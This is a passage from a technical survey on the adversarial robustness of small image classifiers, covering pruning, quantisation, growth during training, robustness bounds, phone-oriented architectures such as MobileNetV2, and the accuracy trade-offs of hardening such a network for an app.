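The dense starting network had 92.26% clean accuracy and only 10.96% robust accuracy, so nearly all the robustness came from fine-tuning after pruning. The fine-tuning method also mattered far more than usual. For the same pruned ResNet, TRADES gave 51.95% robust accuracy and PGD training gave 30.45%, whereas the two differ by less than 2 points in the comparison by Li and colleagues. The PGD training was probably set up poorly. Three ways of scoring channels gave results within a point of one another.

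### Growing a network while it trains

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small network and adds capacity during adversarial training instead of removing it. Each of the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 begins with a quarter of its normal internal width. At regular intervals, one block becomes 15% wider, and a block reaches full width after ten such steps. The new channels start with output weights of zero, so adding them does not change the network's predictions.

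To decide which block to widen, the method passes attacked images through the network and estimates how many independent directions each block's output uses. It divides this number by the block's internal width and widens the block with the highest ratio. If two blocks each use 60 directions and have widths of 100 and 200, the ratios are 0.6 and 0.3, so the method widens the narrower block.

The comparison holds inference operations nearly constant. The full method also uses a stabilising term, which smooths the loss as the weights change.

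| Training | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 1.00 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth | 0.75 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Fixed network, stabilised | 1.00 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Growth in fixed order, stabilised | 1.00 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Guided growth, stabilised (GRAPE) | 0.79 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

The stabilising term alone accounts for 4.4 of the 5.2 points that GRAPE gains over the fixed network. Growth adds another 0.9 points, not much more than the sampling error on 10,000 test images. Ye and colleagues ran only 20-step PGD and left AutoAttack to future work. The 21% saving in parameters at the same robustness is the more useful result for a phone, though the network still needs as many operations as ResNet-18.

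Pruned networks shrink during training and GRAPE networks grow, yet both slightly outperform networks of constant size, so starting large is probably not essential. Both methods change the path of training, as does gradually raising the perturbation budget.

### The information in a mask

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness sets a minimum Lipschitz constant for any network that fits its training data below the noise level, and their version for pruned networks allows for every possible mask. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, refine it by counting only what the mask has learned from the data. Their effective parameter count is

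p_eff = I(mask; data) + (surviving weights) × log₂(1 + 60WJ/η)

where W and J are, as before, the spread of the weights and the sensitivity of the outputs to them. The term I(mask; data) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the mask and the training data share. It is zero for a mask chosen by coin flips and cannot exceed the number of bits needed to write the mask down. With probability at least 1 − δ, any network that fits below the noise level by η has

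K ≥ constant × η × √(δ · nd/p_eff)

The proof follows that of the original law up to the point where a network must correlate with the label noise. A union bound over all functions would then have to cover every mask the method could have chosen. Kumar and colleagues instead use a result from information theory that accounts only for the dependence between the chosen network and the data. The resulting bound is weaker because δ now sits outside the logarithm. For 99% confidence, the bound on K is a tenth of what it would be without the factor δ.

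Under the formula, two networks with the same number of surviving weights can have different minimum Lipschitz constants, depending on how the mask was picked. A mask picked before training and without using the data adds no information, so the result counts as a small network. A mask picked after training may hold many bits about the data, so the minimum Lipschitz constant is lower. This would help to explain why methods that prune at initialisation barely outperform random pruning in ordinary training. The bound still holds when a method searches random subnetworks for one that does well, because testing them on the data puts information into the mask. Robust scratch tickets, for example, start from random weights, but adversarial training selects the mask.

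The pruning mask, which records which weights survive, takes at most 5.2 million bits for ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, or 4.7 bits per surviving weight. At 99% sparsity it takes at most 0.90 million bits, or 8.1 per surviving weight. If each weight counts as 32 bits, the mask raises p_eff by at most 15% at 90% sparsity and 25% at 99%, which lowers the bound on K by at most 7% and 11%. If 8 bits per weight are enough, the mask can raise p_eff by 59% at 90% sparsity and double it at 99%. The mask is therefore a substantial part of the network's capacity only when sparsity is high and the weights are stored at low precision.

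Filter pruning gains almost nothing in this way. ResNet-18 has fewer than 5,000 filters, so the choice of which to keep takes fewer than 5,000 bits to specify. The filter-pruned networks in the earlier table also have the same shape as the dense ones, so they can represent the same functions. Their higher robust accuracy must come from better training.

Kumar and colleagues measured how well small networks could memorise noisy training data, as a stand-in for effective parameters. At equal sparsity, networks pruned during or after training memorised more examples than networks pruned at initialisation. The researchers did not measure adversarial robustness.

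### Counting bits instead of parameters

Quantisation fits the same argument even more directly. A network of p weights with b bits each is one of at most 2^(pb) functions, so the total number of bits, pb, takes the place of the parameter count. The earlier bound for 32-bit weights and exactly fitted random labels then becomes

K ≥ 0.6 · √(nd/(pb))

The table applies this to CIFAR-10 with the full dimension of 3,072.

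| Bits per weight | MobileNetV2 storage | MobileNetV2 minimum K | ResNet-18 storage | ResNet-18 minimum K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.2 MB | 0.87 | 45 MB | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.3 MB | 1.7 | 11 MB | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.2 MB | 2.5 | 5.6 MB | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 MB | 4.9 | 1.4 MB | 2.2 |

Going from 32 to 8 bits doubles the minimum K. For MobileNetV2, the minimum then exceeds the trivial bound of 1.4 but remains well below 8, the earlier rough estimate of the largest K with which a network is still robust at a budget of 8/255. With an effective dimension of 40, every value in the table would be below 1.

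The count also overstates what quantisation removes. A 32-bit weight can take about four billion values, but most neighbouring values give practically the same network. In the version of the law for continuous weights, each weight contributes only log₂(1 + 60WJ/η) bits, so rounding reduces capacity in this sense only when b is below that number.

A network can be both pruned and quantised. A ResNet-18 with 99% of its weights removed and the rest stored at 8 bits needs 0.9 million bits for the weights and up to 0.9 million for the mask that records their positions. The total is about 225 kB, 1/200 of the original 45 MB. The minimum K rises to 5.6, which is close enough to 8 that further compression might reach the limit, at least for a network that fits random labels. HARP reached 45.50% at this sparsity with pruning alone, so its result does not include any loss from rounding the surviving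 weights.

### Rounding and robust accuracy

Rounding weights to 8 bits should do little direct damage. In a linear classifier with 3,072 weights between −0.01 and 0.01 and an average absolute weight of 0.005, an attack of 8/255 can shift the score by 0.48. Rounding the weights typically shifts it by less than 0.001 at 8 bits and about 0.01 at 4 bits, because the rounding errors are roughly random and mostly cancel out. A deep network may amplify these errors from layer to layer, so this estimate only suggests that losses will be small at 8 bits and larger at very low precision.

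*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews ATMC, a framework that combines pruning, quantisation and adversarial training. ATMC's results suggest a trade-off between robustness, clean accuracy and compression. Compression can largely preserve clean and robust accuracy if it takes the adversarial loss into account, but may reduce robustness if it doesn't. A developer who quantises an adversarially trained network should therefore measure its robust accuracy again and, if it has dropped, continue adversarial training with the quantisation in place.

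The robustness of a quantised network is easy to overestimate. Rounding the weights leaves the output a continuous function of the image, but phone software often also rounds the activations, the values that pass between layers. A rounded value stays constant over a small range and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then stalls, as it does on extremely confident networks, and the classifier looks robust. AutoAttack only partly guards against this, because Square Attack is the only one of its attacks that works without gradients.

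The standard way to get useful gradients from a rounded network, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018, is to keep the rounding when computing the output but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Attackers can do this too, since they can rebuild an app's network with the rounding removed. A simpler check is to attack the full-precision version and test the resulting images on the rounded one. If these images fool the rounded network more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is failing.

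*Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* reports a similar check on its pruned MNIST networks, using images made to fool larger dense networks. In eight of nine cases, the pruned network was more accurate on every set of transferred images than under direct attack, and in the ninth the difference was under 0.1 points. This pattern is expected when gradients are working properly, and a quantised classifier should show it before anyone relies on its robust accuracy.

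## Measurements on networks built for phones and edge devices

Pruning and quantisation shrink networks designed for larger hardware, whereas phone networks such as MobileNetV2 are small because they use layers that need fewer parameters and less computation. This design might make these networks more or less robust than their parameter counts suggest. Changing a large network's architecture while keeping its size fixed can add about three percentage points of robust accuracy. There is less evidence for networks of a few million parameters, and nearly all of it comes from 32 × 32 images.

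### Depthwise convolution and the inverted bottleneck

A standard convolution combines neighbouring positions and different channels in one step. With C input channels, M output channels and K × K filters, it has C × M × K² weights. A depthwise-separable convolution uses two steps. The depthwise step applies one K × K filter to each channel separately, which takes C × K² weights. The pointwise step then mixes the channels with 1 × 1 filters, which takes C × M weights. With 3 × 3 filters and 160 channels in and out, a depthwise-separable layer has 1,440 + 25,600 = 27,040 weights instead of 230,400, and the operation count falls by the same factor of 8.5.

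MobileNetV2 is built from inverted bottlenecks, blocks that put a depthwise step between two pointwise ones. With 32 input channels and an expansion ratio of 6, the first pointwise step widens the features to 192 channels, the depthwise step filters each channel separately, and the last step narrows them back to 32. A skip connection adds the block's input to its output. The three steps have 6,144, 1,728 and 6,144 weights, while a standard 3 × 3 convolution on 192 channels would have 331,776. The block is called inverted because the older bottleneck block is narrow in the middle and wide at the ends.

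### Changing the shape at a fixed size

Huang and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks to find the most robust shapes. They compared the inverted bottleneck with the ordinary bottleneck and with the basic block of WideResNets, which has two 3 × 3 convolutions. The basic block was the most robust in their smaller networks, and the ordinary bottleneck was the most robust in their larger ones. The inverted bottleneck was not the most robust at any size. Their smallest network in this comparison had about 36 million parameters, 16 times as many as MobileNetV2, so the ranking may not hold for networks built for phones.

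With the network held at about 267 million parameters and 39 billion operations, robust accuracy under the C&W attack rose from 54.52% with the basic block to 57.78% with an improved bottleneck block. Most of the gain came from splitting each convolution into smaller ones that feed into each other.

Squeeze-and-excitation, which newer phone networks such as MobileNetV3 use, averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to scale the channels up or down. It usually improves clean accuracy under ordinary training, but in their experiments it lowered both clean and robust accuracy under adversarial training. Adding a skip connection around it changed its effect on robust accuracy from a loss of 0.55 points to a gain of 0.98.

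Size alone predicted robustness poorly. Across 343 ways of distributing depth over a network's three stages, the rank correlation between depth and robust accuracy was 0.56, where 1 would mean that deeper networks were always more robust. Across 512 distributions of width, it was 0.22. The best networks had fewer layers and channels in the last stage. The RobustResNet family combines these findings. The table compares it with other networks trained with TRADES at 8/255 on the original images.

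| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.20 | 84.62% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 5.10 | 84.57% | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 4.97 | 84.95% | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.11 | 85.46% | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 85.51% | 52.80% | 26.12% |
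| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 87.10% | 56.29% | 29.00% |

RobustResNet-A1 has about half the parameters of WideResNet-28-10, and its robust accuracy is 2.8 points higher. It is also 1.6 points higher than that of WideResNet-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters as RobustResNet-A1. With 500,000 additional training images, RobustResNet-A1's robust accuracy reached 63.70%. These figures are averages over three runs, and the differences between networks are much larger than the variation between runs.

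A better shape can therefore make up for a large difference in size, at least between 19 and 267 million parameters, but RobustResNet-A1 is still eight times the size of MobileNetV2.

### Architecture search

RobNet and AdvRush in the table came from neural architecture search, in which an algorithm tries many combinations of layers and keeps the ones that score best. RobNet, from *When NAS Meets Robustness*, was 4.2 points less robust than a WideResNet of similar size when Huang and colleagues trained both the same way. Robustness claims for searched architectures therefore need an independent test in which all the networks compared share a training recipe.

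Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025) designed *LRNAS* to search for small networks. It estimates how much each candidate component contributes, then greedily adds the useful ones while keeping the network within its size limit. They report that the resulting networks are more accurate and more robust than earlier lightweight designs under widely used attacks.

A low parameter count does not guarantee a fast network. In *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2021) measured speed on an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier, a small computer for edge devices. A RobNet with 20.8 MB of weights processed 5 images per second, while a WideResNet-28-4 of similar size and robustness processed 17. They attribute the difference to RobNet's irregular layout, which runs inefficiently on the hardware.

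### Wider inverted bottlenecks at 0.4 to 2.3 million parameters

In *Analysing robustness of tiny deep neural networks*, Mousavi, Zoljodi and Daneshtalab studied networks small enough for phones and even smaller devices. They started with MobileNet-tiny, which has six inverted bottleneck blocks, and widened it in two ways. A larger width multiplier adds channels at the ends of each block, while a larger expansion ratio adds them only in the middle. They trained each version with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and attacked it with 20-step PGD.

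They also measured perturbation instability, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. It shows how much an attack changes the predictions, whether or not they were right.

| Width multiplier | Expansion ratio | Parameters (millions) | Operations (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 6 | 0.40 | 16 | 69.23% | 39.91% | 3.75 |
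| 0.35 | 10 | 0.52 | 24 | 75.98% | 46.81% | 4.76 |
| 0.35 | 20 | 0.82 | 43 | 75.54% | 46.30% | 4.51 |
| 0.35 | 29 | 1.09 | 59 | 78.72% | 47.83% | 6.28 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 1.09 | 45 | 78.24% | 48.00% | 5.63 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 2.28 | 91 | 79.15% | 47.11% | 7.27 |

The first 120,000 additional parameters raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points, but further parameters added at most 1.2. Growing the network from 1.09 to 2.28 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by the same amount. Instability almost doubled from the smallest network to the largest, but the wider networks are still more robust than the smallest one because they classify more clean images correctly.

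At 1.09 million parameters, the two ways of widening gave nearly the same robust accuracy. Adding channels at the ends of the blocks was the better choice because it used 23% fewer operations and had lower instability.

Mousavi and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant that grows with both width settings. Their measurements suggest that the function itself also becomes steeper, which the bound alone doesn't show. The average change in output per unit of adversarial change in input rose from 67 to 85. This is compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which sets only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant.

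The plateau at about 1 million parameters may come from the training setup and the choice of checkpoint rather than from inverted bottlenecks. The table reports results for the final weights, and robust overfitting usually hurts larger networks more. TRADES was also run with one fixed λ, which suits some widths better than others.

### Small networks on an edge device

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained several small networks adversarially on CIFAR-10, stopped training early to avoid robust overfitting, and tested them with 100-step PGD at 8/255. The parameter counts below are the reported storage divided by 4 bytes per weight.

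| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with depthwise-separable layers | 1.4 | 80.12% | 48.52% | 120 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 | 79.59% | 48.55% | 70 |
| MobileNetV1 | 3.2 | 79.92% | 49.08% | 125 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 5.8 | 84.00% | 51.80% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 82.41% | 51.55% | 28 |
| ResNet-18, converted after training | 7.6 | 81.17% | 50.98% | 104 |

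Replacing ResNet-18's standard convolutions with depthwise-separable ones removed 87% of its parameters and made it four times as fast, but lowered its robust accuracy by 3.0 points. Robust accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between the networks with 1.4 and 3.2 million parameters.

The last row shows a way to get much of the speed without training a small network. Nine depthwise filters per channel, followed by a pointwise step, can reproduce any 3 × 3 convolution exactly, while an ordinary depthwise-separable layer uses one filter per channel. Dbouk and Shanbhag's conversion uses a number in between, chosen for each channel by how much the approximation is likely to change the network's output. The converted ResNet-18 is nearly four times as fast as the original and loses 0.6 points of robust accuracy, but it needs 29 MB of storage, compared with 12 MB for MobileNetV1. It suits devices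 with little computing power but enough storage.

*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) gives a much worse result for MobileNetV2. After seven-step PGD training, the network had 44.42% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 30.24% under 20-step C&W. An EfficientNet had 45.41% and 46.39% under the same two attacks. MobileNetV2's 14-point gap probably comes from that training run and not the architecture, since Li and colleagues got 45.11% from a PGD-trained MobileNetV2 even under AutoAttack. The gap still shows that testing with PGD alone can make a small network look much more robust than it is.

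The choice between a small and a large network depends on how much the developer values a few more points of robust accuracy. Mousavi and colleagues' network with 1.09 million parameters had 48.00% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, and Huang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 had 56.78% under the same kind of attack. Both were trained with TRADES. The larger network is 8.8 points more accurate, but it has 245 times as many parameters and uses at least 400 times as many operations, however they are counted.

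### ImageNet and skin lesions

Phone cameras take much larger pictures than those in CIFAR-10, so results at ImageNet resolution, usually 224 × 224 pixels, would be more useful to app developers. None of these studies reports AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet for an adversarially trained MobileNet, EfficientNet or small transformer. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong et al., 2021) compared many sizes of MobileNet and EfficientNet on ImageNet, but with ordinary training, so its results do not show how size affects adversarial training.

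The closest figures are for ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million parameters. Dbouk and Shanbhag measured 60.25% clean and 31.94% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 50-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Pruning it with HYDRA to about 1.3 million weights reduced these to 44.60% and 19.53%. The 197-million-parameter Swin-L, which ranks first in Bunzel's comparison, has 62.12% robust accuracy at the same budget, even under AutoAttack.

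Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, tested phone-oriented networks on classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant in 224 × 224 images. After adversarial training, MobileNetV2 had 70.15% clean accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy, or one correct answer on 660 test images. EfficientNet-B2 had 7.42% robust accuracy, while ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had 73.79%.

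Neethunath and colleagues suggest that depthwise-separable convolutions make the mobile networks fragile. This is doubtful, because ConvNeXt also relies on depthwise convolutions. Training problems are a more likely explanation:

- They trained at 2/255 but tested at 4/255, with only 2,637 training images and one run per network.
- EfficientNet-B2's clean accuracy after adversarial training was 46.52%, lower than the roughly 55% that comes from calling every lesion benign.
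- ResNet-50 classified 60.15% of clean images correctly but 82.73% of images altered by FGSM, which should be harder.

The evaluation also used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and adding the other two could only have lowered the scores. The experiment shows that a standard recipe can fail completely on a small network and a small dataset, but it is poor evidence about how robust such a network could be.

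### Fewer classes, smaller budgets and lower resolution

Smaller networks are enough for easier tasks. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2025) measured this by training networks with a single hidden layer of 2 to 64 units to tell two handwritten digits apart. Four units, or about 3,100 parameters, were enough to separate 0 from 1. Separating 4 from 9, which look more alike, took 12 to 24 units, or about 9,400 to 18,900 parameters. Networks close to the minimum size gave very different results between random initializations.

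These are minimum sizes for ordinary accuracy. Kumar tested robustness only against random noise and a blanked-out 7 × 7 patch, not against a white-box attacker. On the harder pair, networks with 64 units withstood both better than networks with 24. With the blanked-out patch, the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.862 for 64 units and 0.847 for 24. A white-box attacker, who can follow the gradient, would do far more damage than random noise, so the sizes needed for adversarial robustness are probably larger.

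The number of classes clearly affects accuracy and has a smaller effect on how much a larger network helps. RobustResNet-A1 had 54.42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.75% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many images of each. RobustResNet-A4 has nearly eight times as many parameters as A1, and its robust accuracy was higher by a relative 3% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100.

Compression gives stronger evidence that harder tasks need more weights. Removing 95% of the weights with HYDRA lowered robust accuracy by only 3.1 points for a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 but by 12.4 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, even though the ResNet-50 kept more than four times as many weights. ImageNet has more classes and 49 times as many input values per image, and none of these studies varied resolution alone, so its effect on the weights needed can't be isolated. Halving an image's height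 and width does reduce the number of operations, because a convolutional layer then has a quarter as many positions to process.

A smaller perturbation budget makes training easier and lowers clean accuracy less. The small MNIST networks, for example, trained successfully at low budgets. Tang and colleagues trained a large transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet with attacks of only 0.5/255. Its clean accuracy fell from 75.13% to 74.68%, while the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under every attack of about that size rose from 19% to 76%. Almost none stayed correct under attacks at 8/255. None of these studies repeated the experiment with a phone-sized network.

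### A designer with three million parameters

Suppose a designer wants an app to sort small pictures into ten classes using a network of about 3 million parameters, which takes up 12 MB at 4 bytes per parameter. If the task is about as hard as CIFAR-10, several measurements of networks close to this size apply. The table combines these measurements with two extrapolations.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Basis |
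|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MobileNetV2, 2.3 million | 91.82% | 0.00% at 8/255 | Measured, AutoAttack |
| PGD at 8/255 | MobileNetV1, 3.2 million | 79.92% | 49.08% at 8/255 | Measured, PGD-100 |
| Distillation at 8/255 | MobileNetV2, 2.3 million | 82.19% | 50.86% at 8/255 | Measured, AutoAttack |
| Distillation at 8/255 | 3 million | about 82% | about 52% at 8/255 | Extrapolated |
| Distillation at 4/255 | 3 million | about 87% | about 67% at 4/255 | Extrapolated |

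The fourth row adds 0.9 points to the measured MobileNetV2 result, the gain that Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formula predicts for going from 2.3 to 3 million parameters. The formula comes from larger networks, so the real gain could be smaller.

The last row is less certain. A network's robust accuracy cannot rise as the attacker's budget grows, so the distilled MobileNetV2's robust accuracy at 4/255 must be between 50.86% and its clean accuracy of 82.19%. The midpoint is 66.5%. Training at 4/255 should give slightly better robustness at that budget and a clean accuracy between those of the ordinary and distilled networks. The midpoint of those two accuracies is 87%. Both midpoint estimates assume that accuracy changes roughly linearly with the budget.

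ε sets how large a change the app is meant to withstand. Values above 8/255 make little sense for images this small, because even at 8/255 some attacked images no longer match their labels. If a person will see the images, 4/255 is a reasonable choice, since it keeps more clean accuracy and larger changes are easier to notice. If no person checks them, as in an automatic identity check, the attacker can make changes larger than any ε, so a larger ε makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

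Before release, the designer should replace the extrapolated figures with AutoAttack results on the app's own images. A network of 3 million parameters is small enough to train separately at perturbation sizes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and compare the results.

### The cost to users who are never attacked

The distilled network's lower clean accuracy affects every user of such an app, though most will never encounter an adversarial image. On 1,000 ordinary pictures, the ordinarily trained MobileNetV2 makes about 82 mistakes and the distilled one about 178. At 4/255, the estimate is about 130 mistakes.

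The loss of clean accuracy is larger on harder tasks. Tang and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 57.8%. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained several architectures against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3. Clean accuracy fell from 73.66% to 56.78% for one architecture and from 60.97% to 41.03%, or by about a third, for the least accurate one.

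Some of this loss in clean accuracy can disappear when a developer fine-tunes the network for another task. After Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the least accurate architecture on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained version reached 95.99% clean accuracy and the normally trained version 95.55%. However, fine-tuning on unmodified images may remove much of the robustness.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much they cost. Let q be the share of images that an attacker has altered by up to 8/255. The ordinary MobileNetV2 is right on 91.82% of the other images and none of the altered ones, and the distilled one is right on 82.19% and 50.86%. The two make equally many mistakes when

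9.63 × (1 − q) = 50.86 × q

which gives q = 16%. Below that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall. But a successful attack on an identity check or a content filter usually does more harm than a mislabelled holiday photo. If it does 100 times as much, the distilled network is the better choice once about one image in 530 is adversarial.
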